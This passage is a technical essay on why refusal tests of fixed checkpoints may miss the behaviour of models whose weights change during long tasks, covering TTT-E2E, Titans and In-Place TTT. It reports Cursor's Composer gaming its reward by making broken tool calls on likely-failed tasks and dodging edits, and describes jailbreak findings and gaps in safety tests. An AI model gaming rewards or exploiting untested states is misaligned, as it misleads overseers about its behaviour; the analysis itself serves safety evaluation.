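# Safety evaluation of language models whose weights change during long tasks

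## What a safety test of a fixed model does and does not cover

A large language model computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. These probabilities depend on the preceding text and on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network influences the others. Safety evaluators normally test one saved set of weights, called a checkpoint, with short prompts and report how it behaved. Most products then serve that same checkpoint to users. Some newer models instead keep changing part of their weights while they read and write, which is called test-time training (TTT). By the end of a long task, such a model differs from the one the evaluators tested, so their results may not fully describe it.

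Weights change through gradient steps. A loss function scores how badly the model predicted some text. The gradient of the loss shows, for each weight, how the score would change if that weight rose slightly, and the step moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \eta\,\nabla \ell(W; x)$$

Here $x$ is the text and $\eta$ is the size of the step. In ordinary training, a developer repeats this step many times before release and then stops. After that, the weights stay the same across conversations, while the content of the context window changes. The context window is the text the model can take into account at once, such as instructions, the conversation so far, documents and tool output.

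A refusal test gives a checkpoint a set of harmful requests, called probes, and measures the share it fulfils, called the attack success rate (ASR). A judge, usually another language model, decides which requests were fulfilled. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) shows the usual procedure. It drew requests from two existing collections, AILuminate and SORRY-Bench, took one response to each, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 label the answer and the reasoning separately as safe or unsafe. Other judges scored some of the material, but their absolute rates were not interchangeable with Haiku's. An ASR therefore depends on the prompt set and the judge as well as the checkpoint, so comparing two states of a model requires the same prompts and the same judge for both.

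A safety test's result should hold after release for two reasons. First, testing a sample of requests lets evaluators estimate how the model will respond to similar ones. If a checkpoint fulfils 40 of 1,000 harmful requests, the true rate for requests of that sort lies, with 95% confidence, between roughly 3% and 5.4%. Second, the deployed model is the same as the tested one. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, expressed this premise in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* as "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and attributes the test's value to the freezing, which keeps a result valid until the developer issues a new version.

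### Weights that move during use

Test-time training carries the weight update over into use. Kim and Kothari (2026), in *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*, write the general form as

$$S_t = U_\theta(S_{t-1}, x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the latest token, $S_t$ is the model's memory after that token, and $U_\theta$ is the update rule, the procedure that turns incoming text into a change of memory. The numbers $\theta$ come from training and do not move during use; they are the slow weights. The part of the memory that the model rewrites as it goes makes up the fast weights. In some designs these are the weights of a small network that takes true gradient steps, in others a simpler, weight-like table. Slow and fast weights together, as they stand when the model computes its next token, are the effective weights. $W_0$ stands for the effective weights before any update (the starting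 state) and $W_i$ for the state after $i$ updates.

DeltaNet, one of the models in Kim and Kothari's experiments, has an update simple enough to follow by hand. Its memory is a matrix $M$ that should return a value $v$ when multiplied by a key $k$. When a new pair arrives, the model computes the error $v - Mk$ and corrects for it:

$$M_{\text{new}} = M + \eta\,(v - Mk)\,k^{\top}$$

For a key $k$ of length one, the output moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards $v$. The output for any other key $k'$ moves by $\eta\,(k \cdot k')(v - Mk)$, so storing one association changes the output for every key that overlaps with $k$. An update on harmless text could therefore, in principle, disturb an unrelated response, though only an experiment can show whether it disturbs refusals.

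The Oxford essay makes a stronger claim, that safety training is stored in the same weights that learning overwrites and that nothing protects it. This fits a system that retrains all its weights. It fits less well when the slow weights stay fixed and only a small memory changes, though a small change can still have a large effect. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, 2026) describes an experiment by Takehi, Khattab and colleagues at MIT in which GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. A capable outside model made that edit deliberately, and a routine update on text the model reads as it works may have a much smaller effect.

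### How long a change lasts

A within-sequence change builds up during an episode (one continuous task or conversation) and disappears at the reset, when the fast weights return to their starting state. The sequence-specific memories of DeltaNet, LaCT and RWKV-7, the three models that Kim and Kothari trained, change in this way. *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025) presents a Google design that also updates its core memory while running, and TTT-E2E trains part of its own network on the text it is processing. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that periodically converts recent context into fast weights and then clears its key-value cache, the store through which a transformer (the standard network design) refers back to earlier tokens. The model can then no longer access the text directly, but the text's effect on the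 weights remains.

In a per-request change, the system takes some gradient steps on the user's prompt, answers with the adapted weights and then discards the adaptation. The steps often update only a LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to the frozen original weights. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) measures refusals in several open-weight models after this kind of training. The boundary between per-request and within-sequence changes is not sharp. For example, *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) includes in its review of earlier methods both agents that keep their adapters for a whole episode and methods that restore the previous weights after each generation.

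If a weight change is kept after a session ends, the next conversation starts with the weights from the last update. The change may apply to one person, one company or every user of a product.

### What runs in products in late 2026

Cursor, which makes a code editor, already retrains its commercial coding model, Composer, on the reactions of live users and keeps the weight changes from each round. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues that Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026, describes the process. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interaction with the current checkpoint, turns users' responses into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, runs the new checkpoint through its evaluation suites and deploys it if no significant regression appears. The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor also has a model called Tab, which predicts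 a programmer's next action and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor has said that rolling out a Tab checkpoint and collecting data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

Each Composer version passes a test before release, and its weights do not change while it is answering, so this is frequent re-release rather than test-time training in the narrow sense. It still shows how training on live use can change behaviour in ways nobody chose. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so a broken call on a hard task carried no penalty, and Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Cursor detected the falling rate of edits through monitoring. Jackson and colleagues name one of their pre-release test suites,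 CursorBench, and do not mention a refusal test.

Customer-specific memory is at the pilot stage. The start-up Engram (2026) announced in June that it trains models to form a compact, continuously improving memory for each client organisation, and that it was testing them with Microsoft in Microsoft 365. This is the company's own account of an early partnership.

The large general assistants, by contrast, still appear to have fixed weights once deployed. In January 2026, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* described the weights of deployed frontier models as frozen and chat "memory" as a separate database that the model consults, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged learning at scale during deployment to be still some way off for such models. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, June 2026) says that existing models cannot effectively move what they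 pick up in context into long-term parameters. The persistent agents that OpenAI, Meta and Google launched this year keep working after a session closes, but Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI* attributes their continuity to retained context and stored information. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* describes Claude Code's "auto memory" as notes on users' preferences. None of this is evidence that the weights change. Whether a system stores what it learns in notes or in weights matters because an operator can delete a bad note but has no comparably reliable way to remove a bad pattern from a network.

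Google's method for consolidating recent experience into long-term weights during an offline "sleep" phase is also still research. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* covers the company's post of 27 October and discusses only what would follow if the design ships. Per-request training has so far appeared in research papers but not in any announced assistant. For within-sequence memory, networks that take true gradient steps as they read are research models, but the simpler delta-rule memory is already used in a released model. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in 2025, uses a gated variant of DeltaNet in three of every four layers.

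Updating a model's weights may also be unnecessary. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes how a model could learn a job without any weight changes if its context window could hold six months of an employee's experience. The safety problem would then concern only long contexts.

### The gap between the tested rate and the rate in use

Let $h(W, c, x)$ be the probability that a model with effective weights $W$, with earlier text $c$ in view, gives a harmful answer to request $x$. A short refusal test runs at $W_0$ with no earlier text, and its result $R_{\text{test}}$ estimates the average of $h(W_0, \varnothing, x)$ over the kind of request in the test set. Users meet $R_{\text{use}}$, the average of $h(W_i, c_i, x_i)$ over the states, texts and requests of real episodes. The difference between the two splits exactly:

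$$
\begin{aligned}
R_{\text{use}} - R_{\text{test}} ={}& \mathbb{E}\,[\,h(W_i,c_i,x_i) - h(W_0,c_i,x_i)\,] \\
&+ \mathbb{E}\,[\,h(W_0,c_i,x_i) - h(W_0,\varnothing,x_i)\,] \\
&+ \mathbb{E}\,[\,h(W_0,\varnothing,x_i)\,] - R_{\text{test}}
\end{aligned}
$$

The top line is drift, the change that accumulated weight updates cause. It is the difference between running the model with updates on and with updates off, given the same text in context. The middle line is the effect of a long context on a model whose weights stay fixed. The bottom line is the mismatch between what users ask and what the test set contains, which is present in every safety test.

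Context alone can substantially change how a fixed model behaves. Anil and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) that filling a fixed model's context with up to 256 invented dialogues, in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, makes the model more likely to comply with the next one. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that retained memory, tool policies and workflows can also alter behaviour while the weights stay the same. An experimenter who finds more harmful answers late in an episode therefore needs to run the same episode with updates off before attributing the change to drift in the weights. This control is imperfect for a model that relies on its fast weights to remember text outside its attention window, because switching the updates off also removes that memory, and the comparison can't separate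 the two effects.

An average over states can also hide which states have high harmful rates. Suppose the harmful rate is 2% for the first nine-tenths of requests in an episode and 30% for the last tenth. The average is 4.8%, which looks tolerable, and a user who runs only short tasks never reaches the requests where the rate is 30%.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, offers a simple statistic for the change between one version and the next: the probability, over a set of requests, that the two versions choose different outcomes, such as answering or refusing,

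$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x}\,[\,g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\,]$$

where $g_t(x)$ is the outcome that version $t$ chooses. It picks up changes that a harm rate misses. If 5% of requests flip from refusal to answer and another 5% flip back the other way, the rate stands still and $D$ is 10%. It does not register a worse answer where there was already an answer, and small values add up. With fixed outcomes for each request, the change over many updates can be as large as the sum of the single changes, so updates that each flip only 0.1% of requests leave room for a change in 30% of them after 300 updates. Nothing forces the flips to accumulate like that, but a reassuring figure for one update does not rule it out.

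### The model and its update rule as one fixed function

A serious objection to treating $W_i$ as a different model is that neither $\theta$ nor the rule $U$ changes in Kim and Kothari's equation. The starting state and the text so far determine the current state, so the probabilities for the next token are one fixed function $F_\theta(x_1, \dots, x_t)$ of that text. An ordinary transformer also carries a state that grows with the text, its key-value cache, and it is not usually considered a new model at each token. On this view, the evaluators who tested the checkpoint tested $F_\theta$, and no untested model appears during the task.

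For within-sequence and per-request updates the description is correct. It also helps the evaluator, who can replay a logged episode from the starting state, with any random choices held fixed, and get the same $W_i$. But a short test is still not enough. Under this description it omits long inputs instead of later states, and there are at least as many of them. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) reports a context window of 1 million tokens for Muse Ember, Meta's smallest model, so a fifty-token probe fills 1/20,000 of the window.

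A fixed function $F$ can behave quite differently at two input lengths, so a test on short inputs may not show how the model behaves on long ones. Kim and Kothari tested their improved DeltaNet, a model of 1.3 billion weights, on BABILong, which buries short reasoning problems in irrelevant text. It answered 23% of questions correctly on inputs of about 4,000 tokens and 9.6% at about 8,000. These figures measure accuracy, not refusals, in a small model with within-sequence memory, and models with fixed weights also do worse on long inputs. For updates in general, *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) argues that black-box tests, which examine only inputs and outputs, cannot guarantee a model's alignment after a later update.

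The objection is weaker when a system keeps its state between sessions, because the input to $F$ then includes earlier sessions, perhaps other people's, that don't appear in the transcript of the present conversation. Two users can type the same words and get different answers, the inconsistency that Goodhart raised with IBM as a security concern. Someone with complete logs could in principle still replay the whole history, but for Composer that would mean replaying billions of tokens from other users for every five-hour cycle. $F$ itself has also changed, because Cursor's engineers rewrote the reward when they found the model exploiting it.

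## TTT-E2E: a model trained on the text it is reading

TTT-E2E takes gradient steps on part of its own weights while it reads, one step for every 1,024 tokens, so an evaluator can calculate how many more updates it makes in a long task than in a short test. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* as a way to handle long texts with less computation. An ordinary transformer uses full attention, which processes every earlier token to predict the next one, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. TTT-E2E uses sliding-window attention, which covers only the last 8,192 tokens, and relies on weight updates to retain information from earlier text. These updates are within-sequence changes because the weights being updated, called fast weights, reset for each new input, as the developer banyan-god notes in a blog post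 about re-implementing the design.

### The inner loop: one step per batch of text

The model learns from the task it was built for, predicting the next token. Its loss on token $x_t$ is

$$\ell_t(W) = -\log p_W(x_t \mid x_0, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $p_W$ is the probability that the model with weights $W$ gave to the token that actually came next. A model that was certain of the right token scores 0, and one that gave it a probability of 1 in 100 scores 4.6. Nobody has to label anything, because the text supplies each answer one token later.

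The model reads a batch of $b$ tokens with its weights held still, averages the gradients of the $b$ losses and takes one step:

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{t=(i-1)b+1}^{ib} \nabla \ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

Here $i$ is the batch number and $\eta$ is again the step size. The model reads batch $i$ in state $W_{i-1}$ and the next batch in state $W_i$. These updates form the inner loop and change only the fast weights in $W$.

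Tandon and colleagues set the batch size $b$ to 1K tokens. Updating the weights after every token would be slow, since the updates cannot run in parallel, and one odd token could badly distort the weights. Batches larger than 1K gave clearly worse predictions. The attention window has to be at least as long as a batch, because the model can access the batch's earlier tokens only through attention until the weights are updated.

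### The outer loop: training for the state after the updates

These steps do not help much if the model was not trained for them. In a small demonstration, Tandon and colleagues removed all attention from a two-block transformer, so that without updates it could predict each token only from the one before. When they had trained the starting weights in the ordinary way, updating on the text improved its predictions only slightly. The same network did almost as well as one with full attention once they had trained its starting weights for updating.

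The preparation is a second training process, the outer loop, which runs before release. It treats each training text as if it were a test text, runs the inner loop on it and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(W_0; X) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(W_{i-1})$$

where $X$ is a training text of $n$ batches and $L_i(W)$ is the average of $\ell_t(W)$ over the $b$ tokens of batch $i$. The model predicts every token with the weights it had before learning from that token's batch, so it never gets credit for text it has already trained on. Averaged over many texts, this loss tells the developer how to adjust $W_0$.

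The adjustment has to account for the way $W_0$ affects all the later states. For the second batch, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{W_0} L_2(W_1) = (I - \eta H)\,\nabla L_2(W_1)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H$ holds the second derivatives of $L_1$ at $W_0$, with zero columns for the weights that do not move. Through the $H$ term, training can favour starting weights from which a gradient step happens to lead somewhere useful. These gradients of gradients are expensive: training is 3.4 times slower than for full attention at a length of 8K tokens, although slightly faster at 128K.

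### Which weights move

A transformer is a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's representation separately. TTT-E2E updates only the MLP layers in the last quarter of the blocks. Tandon and colleagues froze the attention, normalisation and embedding layers because updating them made the outer loop unstable. Their model with 760 million weights has 24 blocks, and the last 6 contain 88 million fast weights, about 12% of the total. When they updated only one or three layers, the model fell behind full attention as texts got longer. Updating twelve layers worked about as well as updating six.

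Each block that changes also contains a second MLP that stays static, as a "safe" store for what the model learned in pre-training. This is sensible, but it is unclear how much the static MLP protects. The published ablations (experiments that vary one design choice at a time) cover the window, the batch size and the number of updated layers, but none removes the static MLP. The static MLP also preserves only its stored weights, not the block's output. Both MLPs feed the same stream of information, so the updated MLP could outweigh the static one if it changes enough.

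Whether the updates could directly change a model's refusals depends on which weights produce them. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) investigated where refusals are stored in two pairs of ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion weights, by copying parts of a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. The 28-layer pair was tested on 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered. Copying all the MLP weights produced 61 refusals, and copying all the attention weights produced 8. When MLP layers were copied in blocks of four, layers 8–11 produced the most refusals, 13, but layers 20–23 produced 11 and the last four layers produced 7. In the 32-layer pair, copying the last eight layers four at a time produced no refusals.

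If a safety-trained TTT-E2E model stored refusals in the same way, much of what it uses to refuse would lie in middle layers whose weights stay fixed, and a smaller part in layers whose weights change. This is an inference from fixed-weight models of a different design. It is only mildly reassuring, because the late layers process the middle layers' output, so changes to the late layers could still disrupt a refusal that starts in layer 8.

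### Loss, speed and exact recall

The largest TTT-E2E model has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 164 billion tokens, first on web pages in sequences of 8K tokens and then on books in sequences of up to 128K. On held-out books, it had a lower loss than a full-attention transformer of the same size, by about the same margin at 128K tokens as at shorter lengths. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, two rival designs with fixed-size memory, did comparatively worse as the texts got longer. TTT-E2E processed 128K tokens 2.7 times faster than full attention on an H100 GPU. NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory*, a plain-language account of the work, reports a 35-fold speedup at 2 million tokens.

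Most of TTT-E2E's improvement in loss over full attention comes from the early part of the text, and the two models are close near the end. The improvement is present even in the first 1K tokens, before any update, as *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) also notes after re-plotting the published curves. Up to that point, the two models carry out the same computation and differ only in their weights. Tandon and colleagues' intuitive explanation is that full-attention weights have to work for every later token, whereas $W_0$ has to work only for the first batch, since updates will supply the weights for the rest. If they are right, the outer loop specialises $W_0$ for the openings of texts, and a safety test that only reaches $W_0$ would measure the model in an unusual state.

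TTT-E2E is much worse at exact recall than a transformer with full attention. In one test, the experimenters hid a pass-key in a long irrelevant text and had the model retrieve it. At 128K tokens, full attention succeeded 99% of the time and TTT-E2E 6%. The rates were 86% and 5% for a hidden number, and 64% and 3% for a long random identifier. A transformer with the same 8K window and no updates scored 7%, 5% and 5%, so the updates did not improve recall in these tests. TTT-E2E's pass-key rate was also close to the share of the text that fits in the window. It scored 46% on 16K texts, where the window covers half, and 6% on 128K texts, where it covers a sixteenth. Apparently the model found the key when it was inside the window and otherwise missed it.

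This matters for safety even if refusals do not drift. An operator may state a rule, such as never to reveal customers' addresses, only once at the start of a long task. After 8K more tokens, the model can no longer attend to the rule, and the recall results suggest that it will have lost the exact wording.

### How many updates a test triggers

After $t$ tokens the model has completed $\lfloor t/b \rfloor$ updates, that is, $t/b$ rounded down. With batches of 1K tokens and a window of 8K:

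| Tokens so far | Updates completed | Weights that compute the next token | Share of the text inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0 | $W_0$ | all |
| 1,500 | 1 | $W_1$ | all |
| 8K | 8 | $W_8$ | all |
| 32K | 32 | $W_{32}$ | 25% |
| 128K | 128 | $W_{128}$ | 6% |

A standard refusal probe and its answer might take 800 tokens together, which is too few to fill the first batch. The weights therefore don't update, and the probe tests only $W_0$. Running 1,000 such probes, each from a reset, tests the same weights 1,000 times. In a 128K-token episode, the model makes about 128 updates, so it answers a harmful request near the end with weights that none of those probes tested.

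Long answers are an exception. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it replies would make nine or ten updates in a single answer, the first on a batch that contains the harmful request. A refusal test of a reasoning model with this design would therefore include later weight states by accident, and the evaluator would need to record the length of each answer to know how many updates had occurred.

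Text that has left the 8K-token window can still influence the model through the updated weights and through the stack of attention layers. Suppose a fact lies 12K tokens back. The current token cannot attend to it, but a token 6K back could, and in the next layer the current token can attend to that one. Each layer extends the reach by up to 8K tokens, so the 32 blocks of the largest model could in principle pass information along for 256K tokens. The windowed transformer without updates has poor recall, which suggests that little exact detail survives being passed through the layers this way. Still, old text can affect the model even with the updates turned off, so an evaluator should not attribute all of an early passage's effect on a late answer to the weights.

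### Learning from its own output

TTT-E2E trains on text it writes in the same way as text it reads. Generated tokens count towards the current batch, and once the batch is full, the model takes a gradient step on it and continues with the new weights. In a long agent task, much of the training text may therefore be the model's own reasoning, including its mistakes.

Tandon and colleagues checked this on short passages. They gave the 3-billion-parameter model 8K tokens from a book, let it write another 8K, and had a separate model, Qwen3-8B, score how predictable the new text was. It scored better than text from the full-attention model, and about 20 samples they inspected looked reasonable. They used a repetition penalty, which discourages a model from reusing words.

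The results change over longer distances. In *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) ran TTT-E2E models over streams of 128K tokens. Each stream opened with real text, after which the model wrote 105 batches of 1K tokens. In one version the model kept the update from each batch it wrote, and in a control it discarded those updates. At intervals the researchers measured the loss on separate passages from books, then restored the model's state so that the measurement could not affect the stream. Keeping the updates raised the final loss by 3.01 nats (the unit of loss defined above) in a model labelled 125M, 6.00 in one labelled 760M and 0.40 in the released 3B model. A rise of 0.40 nats means the model typically gives the right next token about two-thirds of the probability it would otherwise have given it, while a rise of 3.01 means about a twentieth.

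The two versions stayed close together over the shorter original check, so a tester who stopped at 16K tokens would have found nothing wrong.

The damage comes from a loop in which the model learns from its own text and then writes more with the updated weights. When a frozen copy of the starting model wrote the text and a separate copy learned from it, over 98% of the harm disappeared in the two smaller models, even though the learner still trained on generated text. The distance the weights moved did not show whether the training was harmful. In the 125M model, they moved further when the frozen copy wrote the text than they did in the loop, and further still on real text, which improved the predictions. An operator who monitors only how far the weights have moved from $W_0$ could therefore miss the harmful case.

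Luo and colleagues also separated the effect of updates from the effect of context. They recorded a degraded stream and fed it to a copy of the 125M model that had not written it. With updates off, the degraded text in the context window raised the loss on real text by 1.61 nats. Keeping the updates added another 2.27 nats.

Most agents would be less exposed to this harm than a model writing alone, because they keep reading files, web pages and tool results. Replacing 21 of the 105 generated batches with evenly spaced real text left about 7% of the harm. With 33 real batches, 6% of the harm remained when they were spread out and about 60% when they were bunched together. Long unbroken stretches of reasoning are therefore riskier. The harm was also uneven. Late in the streams, Luo and colleagues compared reading a passage with reading it and learning from it. Learning did large harm in 12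 of the 72 comparisons, all from 4 of the 24 recorded streams, while the median harm was close to zero, so a handful of test episodes could easily include none of the harmful streams.

These experiments measured how well the models predict text and did not test refusals, so a higher loss does not show that a model gives harmful answers more often. By the end of its stream, the 125M model was writing almost nothing but repeated phrases. A model in that condition might have a very low attack success rate simply because it can no longer write useful instructions, so a refusal test late in an episode should also check that the model can still answer ordinary questions. The smaller change in the 3B model is more worrying, since a model with slightly worse predictions may remain coherent enough to do harm.

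To fix this, Luo and colleagues test each proposed update on an independent passage of real text and keep the update only if the loss on that passage does not rise. This brought the 125M and 760M models back to about the level of the control version. The test does not check refusals, though an operator could in principle add a set of harmful requests to it.

### What safety training on short chats would reach

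The outer loss scores only the first batch of each text at $W_0$. That batch accounts for 1/8 of the loss on an 8K-token training text and 1/128 on a 128K-token one. The remaining terms train the model to predict well at $W_1$, $W_2$ and so on.

Developers usually use short conversations to teach a model to refuse. Nobody has published safety training of this kind for TTT-E2E, so the rest of this paragraph is inferred from the equations. An 800-token conversation doesn't fill a batch, so the inner loop never runs and every term of the loss is computed at $W_0$. The outer loop then amounts to ordinary fine-tuning. Such training can make the model refuse at $W_0$, but no term in the loss would penalise it for complying at $W_{50}$.

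Refusals might still carry over, because the attention layers, the static MLPs and the whole lower part of the network also learn from the short chats and do not change during an episode. A model with fixed weights has a related problem, because short training chats do not include harmful requests at the end of long contexts. With TTT-E2E, the updates themselves might also undo part of what the model learned from the short chats.

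A possible remedy follows from the same equation. If developers put harmful requests and refusals deep inside long training texts, the loss measures those refusals after many updates, and the outer loop can optimize for starting weights whose updates leave refusals intact. This requires training with gradients of gradients, which is slow. If developers pack several short chats into one training sequence, it also matters whether the fast weights reset at each boundary. If they do, every chat starts from $W_0$. If they don't, later chats start from updated weights, but those updates come only from other short chats. Tandon and colleagues avoided the question in pre-training by discarding all documents shorter than 8K tokens, because resets slowed their system.

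### No refusal test of TTT-E2E

No refusal test or other safety test of TTT-E2E appears to have been published. Tandon and colleagues measured loss, recall, speed and the quality of an 8K-token continuation. They did not study instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, the stages in which a model normally learns to refuse. The project's code page, *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (test-time-training), lists seven released checkpoints, three trained on web text and four trained further on books. None is a chat model or has been trained to refuse, so running a refusal test on them would show little.

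An evaluator cannot just switch TTT-E2E on in an existing chat model. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) points out that many TTT designs need a model that was trained with updating in mind. Tandon and colleagues believe that the outer loop could start from an ordinary pre-trained transformer, so that preparation would take much less compute. banyan-god tried something close to this with Qwen3-4B, adding 672 million fast weights to the last 9 layers and using a simplified outer loop that omits the second derivatives. The early results come from a single training run and cover only loss and perplexity (another way of expressing loss). Anyone who gave a safety-trained chat model the same treatment would have to test its refusals at the new $W_0$, since the outer loop changes the starting weights, and again after long episodes.

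*Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* has the closest refusal measurements, though it tested other open-weight models and updated the weights separately for each request. Training a LoRA adapter on the user's prompt raised the average ASR@10, the share of requests fulfilled by at least one of 10 answers, from 4% to 17%.

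## Titans, In-Place TTT and TTT-NTP: how long an update lasts

TTT-E2E keeps each gradient step at full strength until the reset. Other designs let an update fade as the model reads on, or discard it after one answer. How far a model moves from its starting state in a long task depends on how long updates last and how many there are. The changes described below last for one sequence, except in TTT-NTP, where they last for one request.

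### Memory layers that link keys to values

Many test-time training designs do not train on the next-token loss during use. Each memory layer has a small task of its own, called key-value binding: as in DeltaNet, its memory $M$ should return the value $v_t$ when given the key $k_t$. Two fixed matrices compute the key and the value from the layer's representation of the token, and the loss is the squared error:

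$$\ell(M; x_t) = \lVert M(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$$

To read the memory, the layer uses a third fixed matrix to turn the current token into a query $q_t$, then outputs $M(q_t)$ without changing $M$. Ideally, if a text has linked a customer's name to an account number, a later query that resembles the name returns something close to the number.

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025), from Google, replaces DeltaNet's single memory matrix with a small MLP, which can store relations that one matrix cannot. An outer loop trains the rest of the model before release, and only the MLP's weights change during use.

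### The Titans update

At each token, Titans computes

$$S_t = \mu_t S_{t-1} - \eta_t \nabla \ell(M_{t-1}; x_t), \qquad M_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,M_{t-1} + S_t$$

The gradient is large when the memory returns something far from $v_t$, so Behrouz and colleagues call it the surprise. They found that surprise alone was not enough, because the gradient can shrink to almost nothing after a few large steps, and the memory then fails to store what comes next. They therefore add a momentum term, $\mu_t S_{t-1}$, which repeats a shrinking part of the earlier steps. Ignoring forgetting, if $\mu_t$ were always 0.9, each gradient's total contribution to the memory would approach ten times its initial contribution.

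The forgetting gate $\alpha_t$ shrinks the whole memory before the new write, from no loss at 0 to complete loss at 1. The model computes $\alpha_t$, the momentum coefficient $\mu_t$ and the step size $\eta_t$ from the current token, so a change of subject can switch the momentum off.

Behrouz and colleagues trained models of 170 to 760 million parameters on texts of 4K tokens. They report that Titans finds facts hidden in contexts of over 2 million tokens more accurately than the models they compared it with.

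### How much of a write is left

Each later token multiplies an old write by $1-\alpha$. If the gate is constant, the share left after $n$ tokens is $(1-\alpha)^n$:

| Forgotten per token | Half gone after | Left after 1,000 tokens | Left after 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 tokens | 0.004% | practically nothing |
| 0.1% | 693 tokens | 37% | 0.0045% |
| 0.001% | about 69,000 tokens | 99% | 90% |

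If the memory forgets a constant fraction of its contents per token, updates build up only until it loses as much per token as it gains. If that fraction is 0.1% and writes are similar in size, about 95% of what the memory holds comes from the last 3,000 tokens. A 3,000-token test would then fill the memory about as much as a 100,000-token task. At 0.001%, the test would need about 300,000 tokens. The real forgetting gate varies from token to token, so an evaluator would have to log its values on realistic tasks before choosing a test length.

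This arithmetic covers only a write's direct effect on the weights. While it lasts, a write also changes the gradients of later tokens and the text the model produces, and both of these effects can last longer than the write itself.

Forgetting also shrinks the memory towards zero, whereas a reset would restore its trained values. This is because the gate scales down the starting memory $M_0$ along with every later write. If the gate removes 1% per token, a 50-token probe still runs with about 60% of $M_0$, and a request 1,000 tokens into a task runs with almost none of it. If safety training had stored anything useful in $M_0$, a short test would include its effect, which the model would soon lose in a longer task. The attention layers and other slow weights do not fade.

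The next update also depends on $S_t$, so the memory's weights are not the whole state either. *Universal Test-Time Training* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose layers all share one memory. The model's complete state contains the fast weights, higher-precision running copies of them, the optimiser's buffers and the attention caches.

### Independent tests of Titans

Google published no code with Titans, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt it for *Titans Revisited* and had to choose several details that the original description does not specify. The memory helped in their version. On a film-recommendation task, it raised the mean reciprocal rank (which is 1 when the right film always comes first) from 0.34 to 0.44, compared with 0.45 for BERT4Rec, an established model. Di Nepi and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to how Titans splits its input into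 chunks.

They also froze everything except the memory and trained the memory on news text for 50 epochs (passes over the data). Accuracy at predicting hidden words changed only in the fourth decimal place and slowly fell with further training. They suggest this happened because the frozen matrices that produce keys and values no longer matched the changed memory.

This is weak evidence that memory updates don't change behaviour. The models predicted only about 5% of the hidden words correctly and read sequences of at most 512 tokens. The updates also accumulated over many texts, whereas Titans normally starts each sequence afresh. Average accuracy could also stay stable while a rare behaviour such as refusal changed.

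*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested a very small Titans model on 10 to 50 facts. The paper promotes a rival method that stores facts outside the model. Training loss indicated that the Titans memory had stored every fact, but the model completed only 0–40% of them correctly in free text and chose the right answer 45–85% of the time in multiple choice. Asking such a model what it remembers is therefore a poor way to find out what its weights have stored.

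### In-Place TTT: updates that add up

Titans requires training a new model from scratch. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, ByteDance and Peking University, 2026) adds test-time weight updates to existing transformers. Each MLP in these models has three matrices. The gate and up projections expand a token's representation into a longer vector of activations $z$, and the down projection $D$ maps $z$ back. In-Place TTT freezes the gate and up projections and changes $D$ in selected layers.

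The model processes a chunk of text with the current $D$ and then updates it:

$$D_i = D_{i-1} + \eta\, V_i^{\top} Z_i$$

The rows of $Z_i$ are the activations of the tokens in chunk $i$, and the rows of $V_i$ are targets that a small trained filter computes from neighbouring positions, including those of the next tokens. Chunks of 512 or 1,024 tokens worked best.

Unlike the Titans rule, this one has no forgetting term, and it does not compare what $D$ already returns with the target. The writes simply add up. For a later token with activations $z$, the output is

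$$D_i z = D_0 z + \eta \sum_s v_s\,(z_s \cdot z)$$

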